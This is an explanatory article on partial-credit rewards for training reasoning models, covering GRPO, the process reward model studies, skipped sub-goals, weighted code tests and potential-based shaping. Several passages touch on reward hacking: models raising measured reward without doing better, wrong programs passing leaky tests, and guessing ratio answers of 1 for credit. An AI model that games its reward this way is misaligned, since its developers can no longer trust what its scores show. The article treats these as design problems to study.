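# Partial-credit rewards for multi-step reasoning

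## How reasoning models are trained on final answers, and what that misses

Language models that work on multi-step problems in mathematics, code and other areas usually write out their reasoning before they give an answer. They acquire much of this skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In most of this training, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Partial-credit rewards also reward correct intermediate work, as an examiner gives marks for method, so a model can learn from a solution that ends in a wrong answer.

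An attempt (called a rollout in much of the literature) is one complete solution to a problem that the model writes during training. The reward is the number that the attempt earns. A final-answer reward (outcome reward) depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the model in its current state, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. Training changes those probabilities.

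Reasoning models came to rely on final-answer rewards fairly recently. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, describes an earlier phase, in 2022 and 2023, when developers trained chat models using rewards from a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. Researchers then discovered that rewarding correct final answers could produce long chains of reasoning without a reward model. A prominent example is the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The company chose not to use trained reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored whole answers or single steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward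 without doing the task better.

An answer check is hard to game, but it provides very little information. By Zhang's figures, an attempt runs from about 500 tokens on a school-level problem to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics, and the whole attempt gets a single score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps helped or hurt the result. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026.

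### How GRPO turns answers into updates

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, called the critic, to predict how well an attempt will do. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward from several attempts at the same problem.

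For each problem the model writes a group of G attempts, and a checker gives each of them a reward. The method then computes an advantage for every attempt i:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

An attempt's advantage measures how far its score is above or below the group's average. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this kind of training, points out that this comparison cancels out the question's difficulty, since all the attempts answer the same question. If the advantage is positive, the update raises the probability of every token in the attempt, given the tokens before it, and if the advantage is negative, the update lowers those probabilities. A larger advantage produces a larger change, though a limit called clipping typically stops the update from moving any token's probability more than about 20%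 from its old value. Many runs also add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on how many attempts in the group succeed. If four of eight are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only one of eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38, so a rare success is weighted heavily.

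### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the model makes four attempts at this problem: "A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens for $100 in all. Six pens are broken, and the shop sells the rest at $2 each. What is its profit?" The correct results are 96 pens bought, 90 sold, $180 in revenue and $80 in profit.

| Attempt | Pens bought | Pens sold | Takings ($) | Profit ($) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
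| A | 96 | 90 | 180 | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 96 | 90 | 190 | 90 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 96 | 88 | 176 | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 20 | 14 | 28 | −72 | 0 | −1 |

Attempt A is correct at every step. B makes one error, 90 × 2 = 190, then subtracts correctly. C calculates 96 − 6 as 88, then subtracts 96 (the number of pens) from the takings instead of the $100 cost. These two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. D adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them and never corrects the mistake. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column.

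B and D receive the same −1, although B's only mistake is one multiplication and D misreads the problem at the start. The update lowers the probability of B's two correct opening steps as much as it lowers the probability of the error. C receives the same +1 as A, so the update raises the probability of both of C's errors. An attempt like C, which reaches the correct answer through at least one invalid step, is a flawed positive.

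If the attempts word their steps alike, we can add up the advantages at each step. The first result, 96, appears in A, B and C and gets +1, −1 and +1, for a total of +1, while D's 20 gets −1, so the update favors the correct first step. On the second step, the correct 90 gets +1 from A and −1 from B, which cancel, while the incorrect 88 gets +1 from C. The update therefore favors subtracting 6 from 96 and writing 88 over writing 90.

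Averaging over many groups removes some of this error. A sound step leads to right answers more often than an unsound one, and its advantages sum to a positive number. The harm to B's good steps is therefore mostly noise, which takes extra attempts to average away. Averaging helps less with C. If the flaw is a habit that usually leads to the right answer, repetition strengthens it. The effect is worse on hard problems, because a flawed attempt that happens to reach the only right answer among eight receives the full advantage of +2.65.

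### Early comparisons of step feedback and answer feedback

Researchers had studied sound and unsound reasoning behind answers before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of these two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained one version of the model to imitate full human solutions. They gave another only a few worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on those of its own attempts that reached the right answer.

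Imitation and final-answer training produced similar error rates on answers, 22.3% and 23.5%. But human raters found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation model's solutions with correct answers, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on final answers. Those percentages are rough because they rest on 200 solutions per model and depend on how disagreements between raters are counted. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if both raters had to object, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one objection was enough. In one example, a problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly finds six masks a day, then says "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get the correct answer, 12.

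In the same study, Uesato and colleagues trained two types of reward model. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether an attempt's final answer will be right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and here it learned from human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. Unexpectedly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77%. When they used the outcome reward model instead of the plain answer check during training, the share of right answers with flawed solutions fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suggest that recognizing a good step is simpler for such a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may hold only for mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

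Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with the 1,560 solutions that Uesato's team had annotated. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one to submit. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent examinations, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions.

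The large models had learned from different data, which made them hard to compare, so Lightman's team also trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the type of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. The team thinks this doesn't really conflict with the earlier result, because a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of answer labels, which is roughly the situation Uesato and colleagues were in. They attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from being told that one more solution is wrong, but a good deal from being told where the error is.

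Lightman and colleagues' result concerns choosing among finished solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result does not establish that rewarding steps makes a better solver. *DeepSeekMath* did train the solver with reinforcement learning, and it compared two forms of GRPO. The basic form gives each attempt a single score. In the other, a process reward model scores each step, and every token is credited with the normalized scores of the steps from that point on. The step-scored form did better. In both forms the scores came from trained reward models, which DeepSeek stopped using for reasoning tasks a year later.

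### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

If all four attempts at the pens problem resemble B and D, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. Training then does not favor B's nearly correct solution over D's. If all four resemble A and C, every reward is 1, every advantage is again 0, and the errors in C go uncorrected. In either case, if the run includes a penalty for drift, that penalty is the only influence on the model for that problem. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that it can lead to unlearning on hard problems.

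The chance of this follows from the model's success rate. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group therefore teaches nothing with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each of G attempts, the chance that all the attempts get the same reward is under 1% at p = 0.5 and G = 8. With p = 0.02, it is about 85%, almost entirely because every attempt fails. All-wrong groups are the more serious loss, since the model has little left to learn about answers from a problem it always solves. Larger groups help only up to a point. With 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used in *DeepSeekMath*, a problem with p = 0.02 still produces an all-wrong group 27% of the time, and the model has to generate eight times as much text. With p = 0.001,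 64 attempts all fail 94% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues counted these groups before and after one epoch of GRPO (one pass through the training problems). They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on MATH and the harder DAPO-MATH problem set, with eight attempts per problem.

| Model | Training problems | All-wrong before | All-wrong after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
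| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On the harder set, roughly four groups in five gave no training signal, and an epoch of training barely changed that. The MATH figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are somewhat suspect. After training, that model answered 61.67% of a set of MATH test problems correctly, so it got about 38% wrong. The share of all-wrong groups cannot exceed the share of wrong answers on the same problems, but here the two are about equal. This may be because the training and test problems differ, as do the sampling settings. If not, either the model solves nearly every problem always or never, or something other than weak reasoning, such as a strict answer format, is making whole groups fail. The smaller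 model also had to finish within 512 tokens, which cuts off long solutions.

Counting all-wrong and all-right groups together can mislead. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a GRPO run on MATH with eight attempts per problem and found groups whose attempts all received equal rewards at 58.77% of the run's 16,882 training steps. This share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. In the *VeriGate* experiments, the share of all-wrong groups fell over an epoch. These findings are compatible because all-right groups become more common as a model improves.

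### Deciding whether partial credit is worth adding

Partial credit is promising mainly because it makes all-wrong groups informative. With half marks for its two correct results, B would score above D, and the model could learn from the difference. The share of all-wrong groups is therefore a good first estimate of how much partial credit could help. A designer can measure this share before training by having the starting model attempt each problem as many times as it will in the training run, under the same length limit.

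Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how many of their groups give no training signal because every attempt gets the same score. Suppose both average 50%, with eight attempts per problem. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, under 1% of its groups will be all right or all wrong. If the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, all of its groups will be. *What Broke & Why* advises logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups separately, starting at the first training step, because too many all-wrong groups mean the model needs easier problems and too many all-right groups mean it needs harder ones.

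Partial credit has little to recover when the model fails every attempt on only a few problems. After one epoch of GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Agrawal and colleagues found that every attempt failed on only 280 GSM8K problems, under 4% of the training set, compared with 2,969 MATH problems, about 40%. On a set like GSM8K, the case for rewarding steps therefore depends almost entirely on attempts like B and C, where step rewards could make training less noisy or reasoning sounder.

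A large all-wrong share is worth investigating before redesigning the reward, because the answer checker may be rejecting correct answers or the length limit may be too tight. A large share also doesn't mean that a run has failed. *What Broke & Why* describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition mathematics in which 70% of steps showed zero reward. The team had already written the order to stop the run when they realized that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. An earlier run had exactly zero reward for 156 steps, with no mixed groups, and was learning nothing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) does report a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the all-wrong share and performance across training checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, since a poorer model will fail more problems outright whatever the reason for its weakness.

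Agrawal and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can learn from failed groups. When they trained the small model on only the 2,969 hard MATH problems, ordinary GRPO reached 20.0% on the MATH test problems, compared with 39.8% after training on the full set. Two methods that used a process reward model's step scores reached 35.0% and 36.4% after training on the same hard problems. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of partial credit, because the experimenters chose only problems on which a final-answer reward provides almost no training signal.

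It also matters whether the model's chance of success is low or zero. Choosing problems more cleverly cannot show which, because selection can only move effort toward problems that already yield a signal, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) observes. Making more attempts on a sample of the all-wrong problems will show which of them the model can occasionally solve. When the model can never solve a problem, some forms of partial credit fail along with the final-answer reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved. They tried two methods that score a step by how many sampled continuations from it succeed. No continuation succeeded, so no step earned any credit. Continuations from a stronger model did produce step scores, but the trained model still failed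 and often lapsed into repeating characters.

Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles worked, even with a reward only for the final answer. The choice of easier puzzle mattered, because two other simplified versions taught the model shortcuts that were useless on the hard one. This is one artificial task and one small model, but the underlying problem is general. A score estimated from eventual success gives no signal if the model never succeeds, whereas the model can still earn credit for an intermediate result that a program can check.

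The remaining consideration is compute, and the most discouraging evidence comes from Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), who compared methods on equal computing budgets in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. Scoring steps with four continuations from each of five points in a solution accounted for 91% of the generated text. For the same number of tokens, training with a final-answer reward made 584 updates and training with step scores made 50, and the step-scored model finished 14.3 percentage points lower on held-out MATH problems. None of four variants beat the final-answer reward even when given equal training time. Choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time helped by 1.7 and 0.8 points on two of the six small models tested, though a better learning rate could also produce much of that gain. All four variants used continuations. Singh and colleagues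 also tested step scores that took less compute, using a simple predictor that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state partway through a solution. They used its estimates in two ways, and neither showed a gain once all the compute was counted. For the same number of tokens, both finished within two points of the final-answer reward; for the same training time, they trailed it by 1.2 and 0.7 points. Both continuations and the predictor estimate the chance of eventual success, so these results apply less directly to credit for intermediate results that a program can check.

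Together, these results favor trying easier or better-chosen problems first, then adding partial credit if the share of all-wrong groups stays high and there is a practical way to judge the steps. Once partial credit is added, the formula above no longer describes the reward. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that graded rewards can be equal or nearly equal for reasons other than every attempt being right or every attempt being wrong. For example, two failed attempts may each earn half marks for different steps. To tell whether all-wrong groups are becoming less common, a designer should keep counting them by final answer, regardless of the total reward each attempt receives.

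## Giving credit for intermediate results that can be checked

The most reliable partial credit pays for intermediate results that a program can compare with known correct values. The simplest version is the fraction of those results that an attempt gets right:

reward = correct intermediate results ÷ intermediate results checked

The pens problem has four such results, counting the final answer: 96, 90, $180 and $80.

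| Attempt | Correct results | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all four | 1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| B | 96, 90 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 96, 80 | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| D | none | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |

The update no longer penalizes B's sound opening steps or reinforces C's two errors, and D now scores below B. In a group of wrong attempts, half like B and half like D, those like B would get +1 and those like D would get −1. But B and C now get the same score, even though only B's method is sound.

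To calculate this reward, a program needs a list of correct values and a fixed place in each attempt to look for the model's values. Designers often get both by writing sub-questions into the prompt and asking the model to answer each one between markers. The sub-questions make the problem easier by revealing a route to the answer, so the model gets less practice at finding one.

### Numerical sub-goals in geometry

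Formal proofs are a convenient source of intermediate results. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, used them to build Sub-Goal Verifiable Reward. They used TrustGeoGen, a program that generates plane-geometry problems with proofs and verifies that each statement in a proof can be derived. They turned each statement into a sub-goal, a question with a numerical answer. For example, the statement that segments AB and CD are equal becomes a question about the ratio of their lengths, with the answer 1. The last sub-goal is the original question. The model receives the problem with the full list of sub-goals and fills in a value for each. Its reward, called the skeleton rate, is the fraction of sub-goals it gets right.

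Chen and colleagues trained two open models that accept images, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on only 256 problems. On 256 held-out problems from the same source, the larger model's skeleton rate rose from 50.2% to 87.7%. The share of its solutions with every sub-goal right rose much less, from 2.3% to 15.2%. When the model was rewarded only for getting every sub-goal right, that share was lower, at 9.4%.

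The paper's headline gain of 9.7 percentage points in geometry is misleading because the average includes three measures of the sub-goals that the model trained on. On six other geometry tests, the larger model's final-answer score rose by an average of 4.0 points. That model also improved from 59.2% to 63.2% on MATH-500, a set of general mathematics problems, without training on any such problems.

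Those gains are relative to the untrained model. Training with a final-answer reward is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 43.4% across the same six tests, compared with 49.6% for the skeleton rate. Part of that gap comes from a single test on which final-answer training lost 14 points. Without that test, the gap is 4.1 points. Scores on the held-out problems are less useful for this comparison because the paper lists identical figures for both model sizes after final-answer training, which looks like a copying error.

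Many answers are harder to compare than numbers. In *StructVRM* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team estimates that simple rules can check only about 63% of the questions in a sample of real exams. The rest include questions with several blanks and questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. The team trained a model to mark each sub-question right or wrong against a reference answer, and used the average mark as the reward. The marking model agreed with human experts 96.83% of the time.

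On the team's own science benchmark, the full system scored 79.23, compared with 76.66 without the marker and 75.47 without reinforcement learning. The marker accounts for about two-thirds of a fairly small gain. Some of its contribution may come from recognizing correct answers in unfamiliar wording, which would help even without partial credit.

### Passing some of the tests in code

Programming problems already come with many small checks, typically dozens of tests per problem. The usual reward is 1 if a program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The obvious way to give partial credit is to reward the share of tests passed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that this greatly reduced the number of groups with equal rewards. But used alone, it led to worse results than the all-or-nothing reward on three of five benchmarks. On problems from the programming contest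 site Codeforces, the model solved 29.4% after training on the share of tests passed and 31.6% after all-or-nothing training.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of easy tests. They measured how often programs by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B passed each test before training. On 53% of the problems in their training collection, more than nine-tenths of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. To see the effect, let p_j be 1 if a program passes test j and 0 if it fails, let ρ_j be the share of the group's programs that pass it, and let w_j be the test's weight. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the program's advantage is

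advantage = sum over all tests of w_j × (p_j − ρ_j)

In one of their examples, 95% of programs pass each of 100 easy tests, and 20% pass a single hard test. A program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones gains 0.8 for the hard test but loses 5 for the easy ones, because the average program passes 95 of them. With equal weights its advantage is −4.2, so training discourages the program even though it passed a test that most programs fail.

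Giving harder tests more weight is not enough to fix this. With a weight of exp(−2ρ_j), an easy test has a weight of 0.15 and the hard one 0.67, but the program's advantage is still −0.21. Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, also divides each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. The 100 easy tests then have a combined weight of 0.15, and the advantage becomes +0.53. VeRPO adds this advantage to a separate one for passing the whole suite.

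When Qwen3-8B wrote one program per problem, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. The gain was 3.12 points when the model had up to four tries and saw the test results after each. On Codeforces problems, the score rose 8.83 points, from 31.61% to 40.44%. About 3 of those points came from other changes, since VeRPO without its partial credit reached 34.68%. Most of the rest came from the weighting, since the model reached only 35% to 36% when the same whole-suite reward was combined with either the plain share of tests passed or difficulty weights alone. The extra calculation took less than 0.02% of training time, far less than scoring steps with continuations.

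Easy partial successes can slow training in another way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers outputs that must satisfy two requirements, with a reward of 0.5 for each. If the model is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones, it can stall on the partly correct ones, and rewarding only full success can teach both requirements faster. But in some cases where one requirement started much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly from partial rewards and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. Starting success rates alone therefore aren't enough to predict which reward will work better, and a designer needs a short trial run with each.

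### Finding useful facts in search questions

A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and then answers a question. Some questions require several facts from different documents. If the designer knows which documents contain those facts, it is easy to give the agent partial credit for finding them. *S³-R1* (2026) averages a score of 1 or 0 for the final answer with the share of the known supporting documents that the agent found. An agent that finds every document but answers wrongly earns 0.5.

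Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined where credit for intermediate results helps in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. They built 14,000 questions with known supporting passages and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them, giving extra credit for each query that found new evidence. The model's F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) averaged 54.34 over seven benchmarks, compared with 51.25 when it was trained with only a final-answer reward.

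They then limited the extra credit to groups whose answers all scored the same, and the average fell to 52.07. When they limited it to the other groups, the average was 54.02. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on giving extra credit to all-wrong groups. Each restriction also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison is not exact.

Lists of supporting documents are often unavailable. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), from Nanjing University and Ant Group, estimates the usefulness of each fact from the attempts themselves. Its agent, FactAgent, records what it finds as short structured statements. A program groups statements with the same meaning across all the attempts at a question, then calculates

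estimated success = (successful attempts containing the fact + 0.5) ÷ (attempts containing the fact + 1)

The added constants prevent one lucky success from producing an estimate of 100%. A fact's usefulness is its estimated success rate minus the group's overall success rate. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. A fact that appears in three attempts, all successful, has an estimated success rate of 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875 and a usefulness of 0.875 − 0.5 = +0.375. A fact that appears in four attempts, one of them successful, has an estimated success rate of 1.5 ÷ 5 = 0.3 and a usefulness of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

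The program adds up the usefulness of the distinct facts recorded so far and compresses the total to between −1 and 1. The reward for recording a new fact is the change in this number, and repeating a fact earns nothing. Four-fifths of the reward goes to the step that recorded the fact and one-fifth to the search that found it.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the best competing method. Without the fact rewards, its accuracy fell to 40.5% overall, and from 45.8% to 31.4% on questions that need several facts. These drops probably overstate the value of the rewards, because the version without them did worse than Search-R1, a simpler agent trained on final answers, which reached 43.2%. FactAgent has to learn the unusual skill of recording facts, and a final-answer reward does little to teach that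 skill.

This method is also weaker than checking facts against a list, because it measures only whether a fact tends to appear in successful attempts. When all eight attempts in a group are wrong, the formula gives +0.25 to a fact found by one attempt and +0.06 to a fact found by all eight, so the reward favors rare facts whether or not they are relevant.

### Valid shortcuts and faulty checks

A fixed list of intermediate results can penalize a good solution. In the pens problem, a model could reason that 96 pens would bring in $192, subtract the $100 cost to get $92, then subtract $12 for the six broken pens. Every step is correct, and so is the answer of $80, but the attempt earns 0.5, the same as B, because it never states 90 or $180. An attempt that finds 96, 90 and $180 but gets the last subtraction wrong earns 0.75.

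*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) handles this by counting every listed result as reached once the model reaches the goal. The shortcut then earns 1, but so does the flawed attempt C, because its final answer is also correct. The designer has to decide whether it is worse to reward unusual but valid solutions too little or flawed ones too much. Putting the sub-questions in the prompt reduces the problem, since the model then has to answer each of them whichever route it takes.

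The checks can also be too easy to pass. In Chen and colleagues' geometry problems, every statement that two lengths are equal becomes a question about their ratio, and the answer is always 1. A model could therefore earn some credit by answering 1 whenever a sub-goal asks for a ratio.

Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of faulty checks in code, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One group of copies earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

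In the group that used the original tests, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were false passes, meaning they failed the larger set of tests. Some of these programs were correct but failed because the larger set contains faulty tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and estimated that 47.57% were wrong programs, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faulty tests.

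Random marking errors tend to average out over training, but errors from a gap in a test suite don't, because the same wrong program passes every time. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger set of tests, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs.

Even so, the damage was small. After 400 training steps, the models trained on the larger test set were ahead by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with an estimated likely upper limit of 0.75 points. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. These results are reassuring only for small models, short tasks and short training runs. Programs in the study also had to pass every test, whereas partial credit rewards programs for passing some of them, which gives wrong programs more ways to get a reward.

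Zhang also found a low-compute way to locate the gaps before training. The starting model writes 16 programs for each task, and the designer counts how many pass the original tests but fail a stricter set. This count predicted where false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Choosing how many results to check, and how to count them

More intermediate results usually help. As Chen and colleagues hid more of the sub-goals during training, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell steadily, from 37.0% with none hidden to 33.5% with only the final answer left. One general reasoning test was an exception and scored best when 30% were hidden. A longer list of results makes ties between attempts less likely, but it also reduces the final answer's share of the reward, from a quarter in the pens problem to a twentieth in a list of 20. Giving the final answer a fixed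 share, as *S³-R1* does, avoids this.

Weighting by difficulty matters most when many checks are easy and nearly identical, as in code. A short list of distinct sub-questions may not need explicit weights. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn a reference solution into a series of sub-questions that ends with the original problem. They calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each sub-question and apply it only to the text that answers it. A sub-question that every attempt gets right therefore has no effect on the update, while a rare correct answer counts heavily. In half of the attempts, the model is given only the original problem, so it also practices without the sub-questions.

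The designer must also decide whether a correct result should count when an earlier one is wrong. Jiang and colleagues stop giving credit at the first wrong sub-answer, so a sequence of right, right, wrong, right earns credit only for the first two. In the pens problem, this cuts C's reward to 0.25 and leaves B's at 0.5. The four advantages become about +1.52, +0.17, −0.51 and −1.18, which breaks the tie in B's favor. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *SCOPE-RL* to keep the model from earning credit for later answers that it can guess.

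Both methods improved on ordinary GRPO. Jiang and colleagues report average gains of 4.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used sub-questions only for problems the model solved less than half the time, and this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.80% to 65.86%. These gains reflect the sub-questions as well as the order rule, so they don't show how much the rule contributes.

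Huang and colleagues tested order in their search experiments by crediting evidence either as soon as the agent found it or only after the agent had found the facts that evidence depended on. They also compared adding the credit to the whole attempt's reward with giving it to the query that found the evidence.

| Where the credit goes | Credit at once | Credit after prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | 52.64 | 52.82 |
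| Query that found the evidence | 54.34 | 52.96 |

Withholding credit until prerequisites were met made almost no difference when the credit went to the whole attempt, but lowered the score by 1.38 points when it went to individual queries. This does not necessarily conflict with the mathematics results. A relevant document is useful whenever the agent finds it, but a correct number that follows a wrong one is often a guess or, as in attempt C, the result of errors that cancel out.

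Checking errors also do more harm under an order rule, because one wrongly rejected answer cancels the credit for everything after it. If a marker as accurate as the one in *StructVRM* made independent errors on 3.17% of sub-questions, it would misjudge at least one answer in about 15% of attempts with five sub-questions.

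## Giving credit for progress toward the answer

Counting the correct results at the end of an attempt doesn't show which steps produced them. A designer can instead score the partial solution after every step and reward each step for the change in that score. This score, called the potential, measures how close the partial solution is to success. The approach is older than language models, and an associated theorem describes when a designer can safely add extra rewards.

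### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best way to do it. The reward they proposed is the difference in potential across a step:

reward for a step = γ × potential after the step − potential before it

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, there is no discounting, and the added reward is the rise in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward preserves the best policy whatever the potential is. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will do the same. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives ways to build a potential from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals reached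 so far.

The reward has to be the difference in potential between successive states so that a learner can't gain by going in loops. Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who simply rewarded reaching useful states found that a learner could collect more reward by visiting the same state repeatedly. If the reward is the difference instead, the learner loses on leaving a state the amount it gained on arriving.

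Without discounting, the rewards in an attempt also telescope. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to the final potential minus the starting one. Every attempt at a problem has the same starting potential, but the final potential can differ, and Grześ showed that this can break the guarantee. In his example, a good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while a bad ending has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the good ending earns 110 and the bad one 1,000. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops fixes this, because the last step then subtracts whatever potential the attempt has built up.

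In the pens problem, let the potential be the share of the four listed results that the attempt has found, set to zero at the end. The step rewards are then as follows, with the final-answer reward included in the last step.

| Attempt | Pens bought | Pens sold | Takings | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
| B | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 1 |
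| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals equal the original final-answer rewards, so GRPO would compute the same advantages as before. The same happens with any potential that ends at zero, because the extra rewards sum to minus the starting potential. All the attempts share that constant, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. Undiscounted shaping of this kind therefore affects training only when steps receive separate credit. If each attempt gets a single score, a group of all wrong answers still provides no training signal.

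Singh and colleagues give a minimal example of a two-token attempt in which the potential goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. The rewards are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, but crediting them separately still produces an update. Singh and colleagues caution that a nonzero update in an otherwise uninformative group does not necessarily improve the model.

There are two common ways to credit steps separately. The first gives each step only its own reward. For attempt B, this rewards the two correct opening steps, but the −0.5 lands on the final subtraction, which is valid, instead of on the faulty multiplication before it. The second gives each step the sum of the rewards from that point on, as the step-scored form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* did. With a potential of zero at the end, that sum simplifies to

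credit for a step = final-answer reward − potential before the step

B's four steps then get 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.5. The subtracted potential depends only on what came before the step, so over many attempts it doesn't change which next step the training favors, only how noisy the updates are. To learn from problems that the model never solves, a designer therefore has to use a reward that the theorem doesn't cover, either by crediting each step with only its own rise in potential or by not resetting the potential to zero when an attempt fails.

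Under GRPO, multiplying the extra reward by a small number may not keep it from dominating. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that when every attempt in a group fails and the attempts differ mainly in their extra reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier. Two failed attempts with totals of 0.01 and 0 get advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as they would with totals of 1 and 0. The advantages can therefore be large even when telescoping keeps the total small.

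### Matching points in a reference solution

A potential can come from a reference solution, a worked solution known to reach the right answer. Preston Fu, Kevin Frans and colleagues use one in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. For ordinary mathematics problems, a language model first breaks the solution into 6 to 12 reasoning points, which are results that later steps can use without deriving them again. Two attempts that prove the same lemma in different ways have reached the same point.

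A second language model reads the attempt up to a given place and marks which points appear in it. The potential is the number of points reached, and

reward for a segment = points reached by its end − points reached by its start

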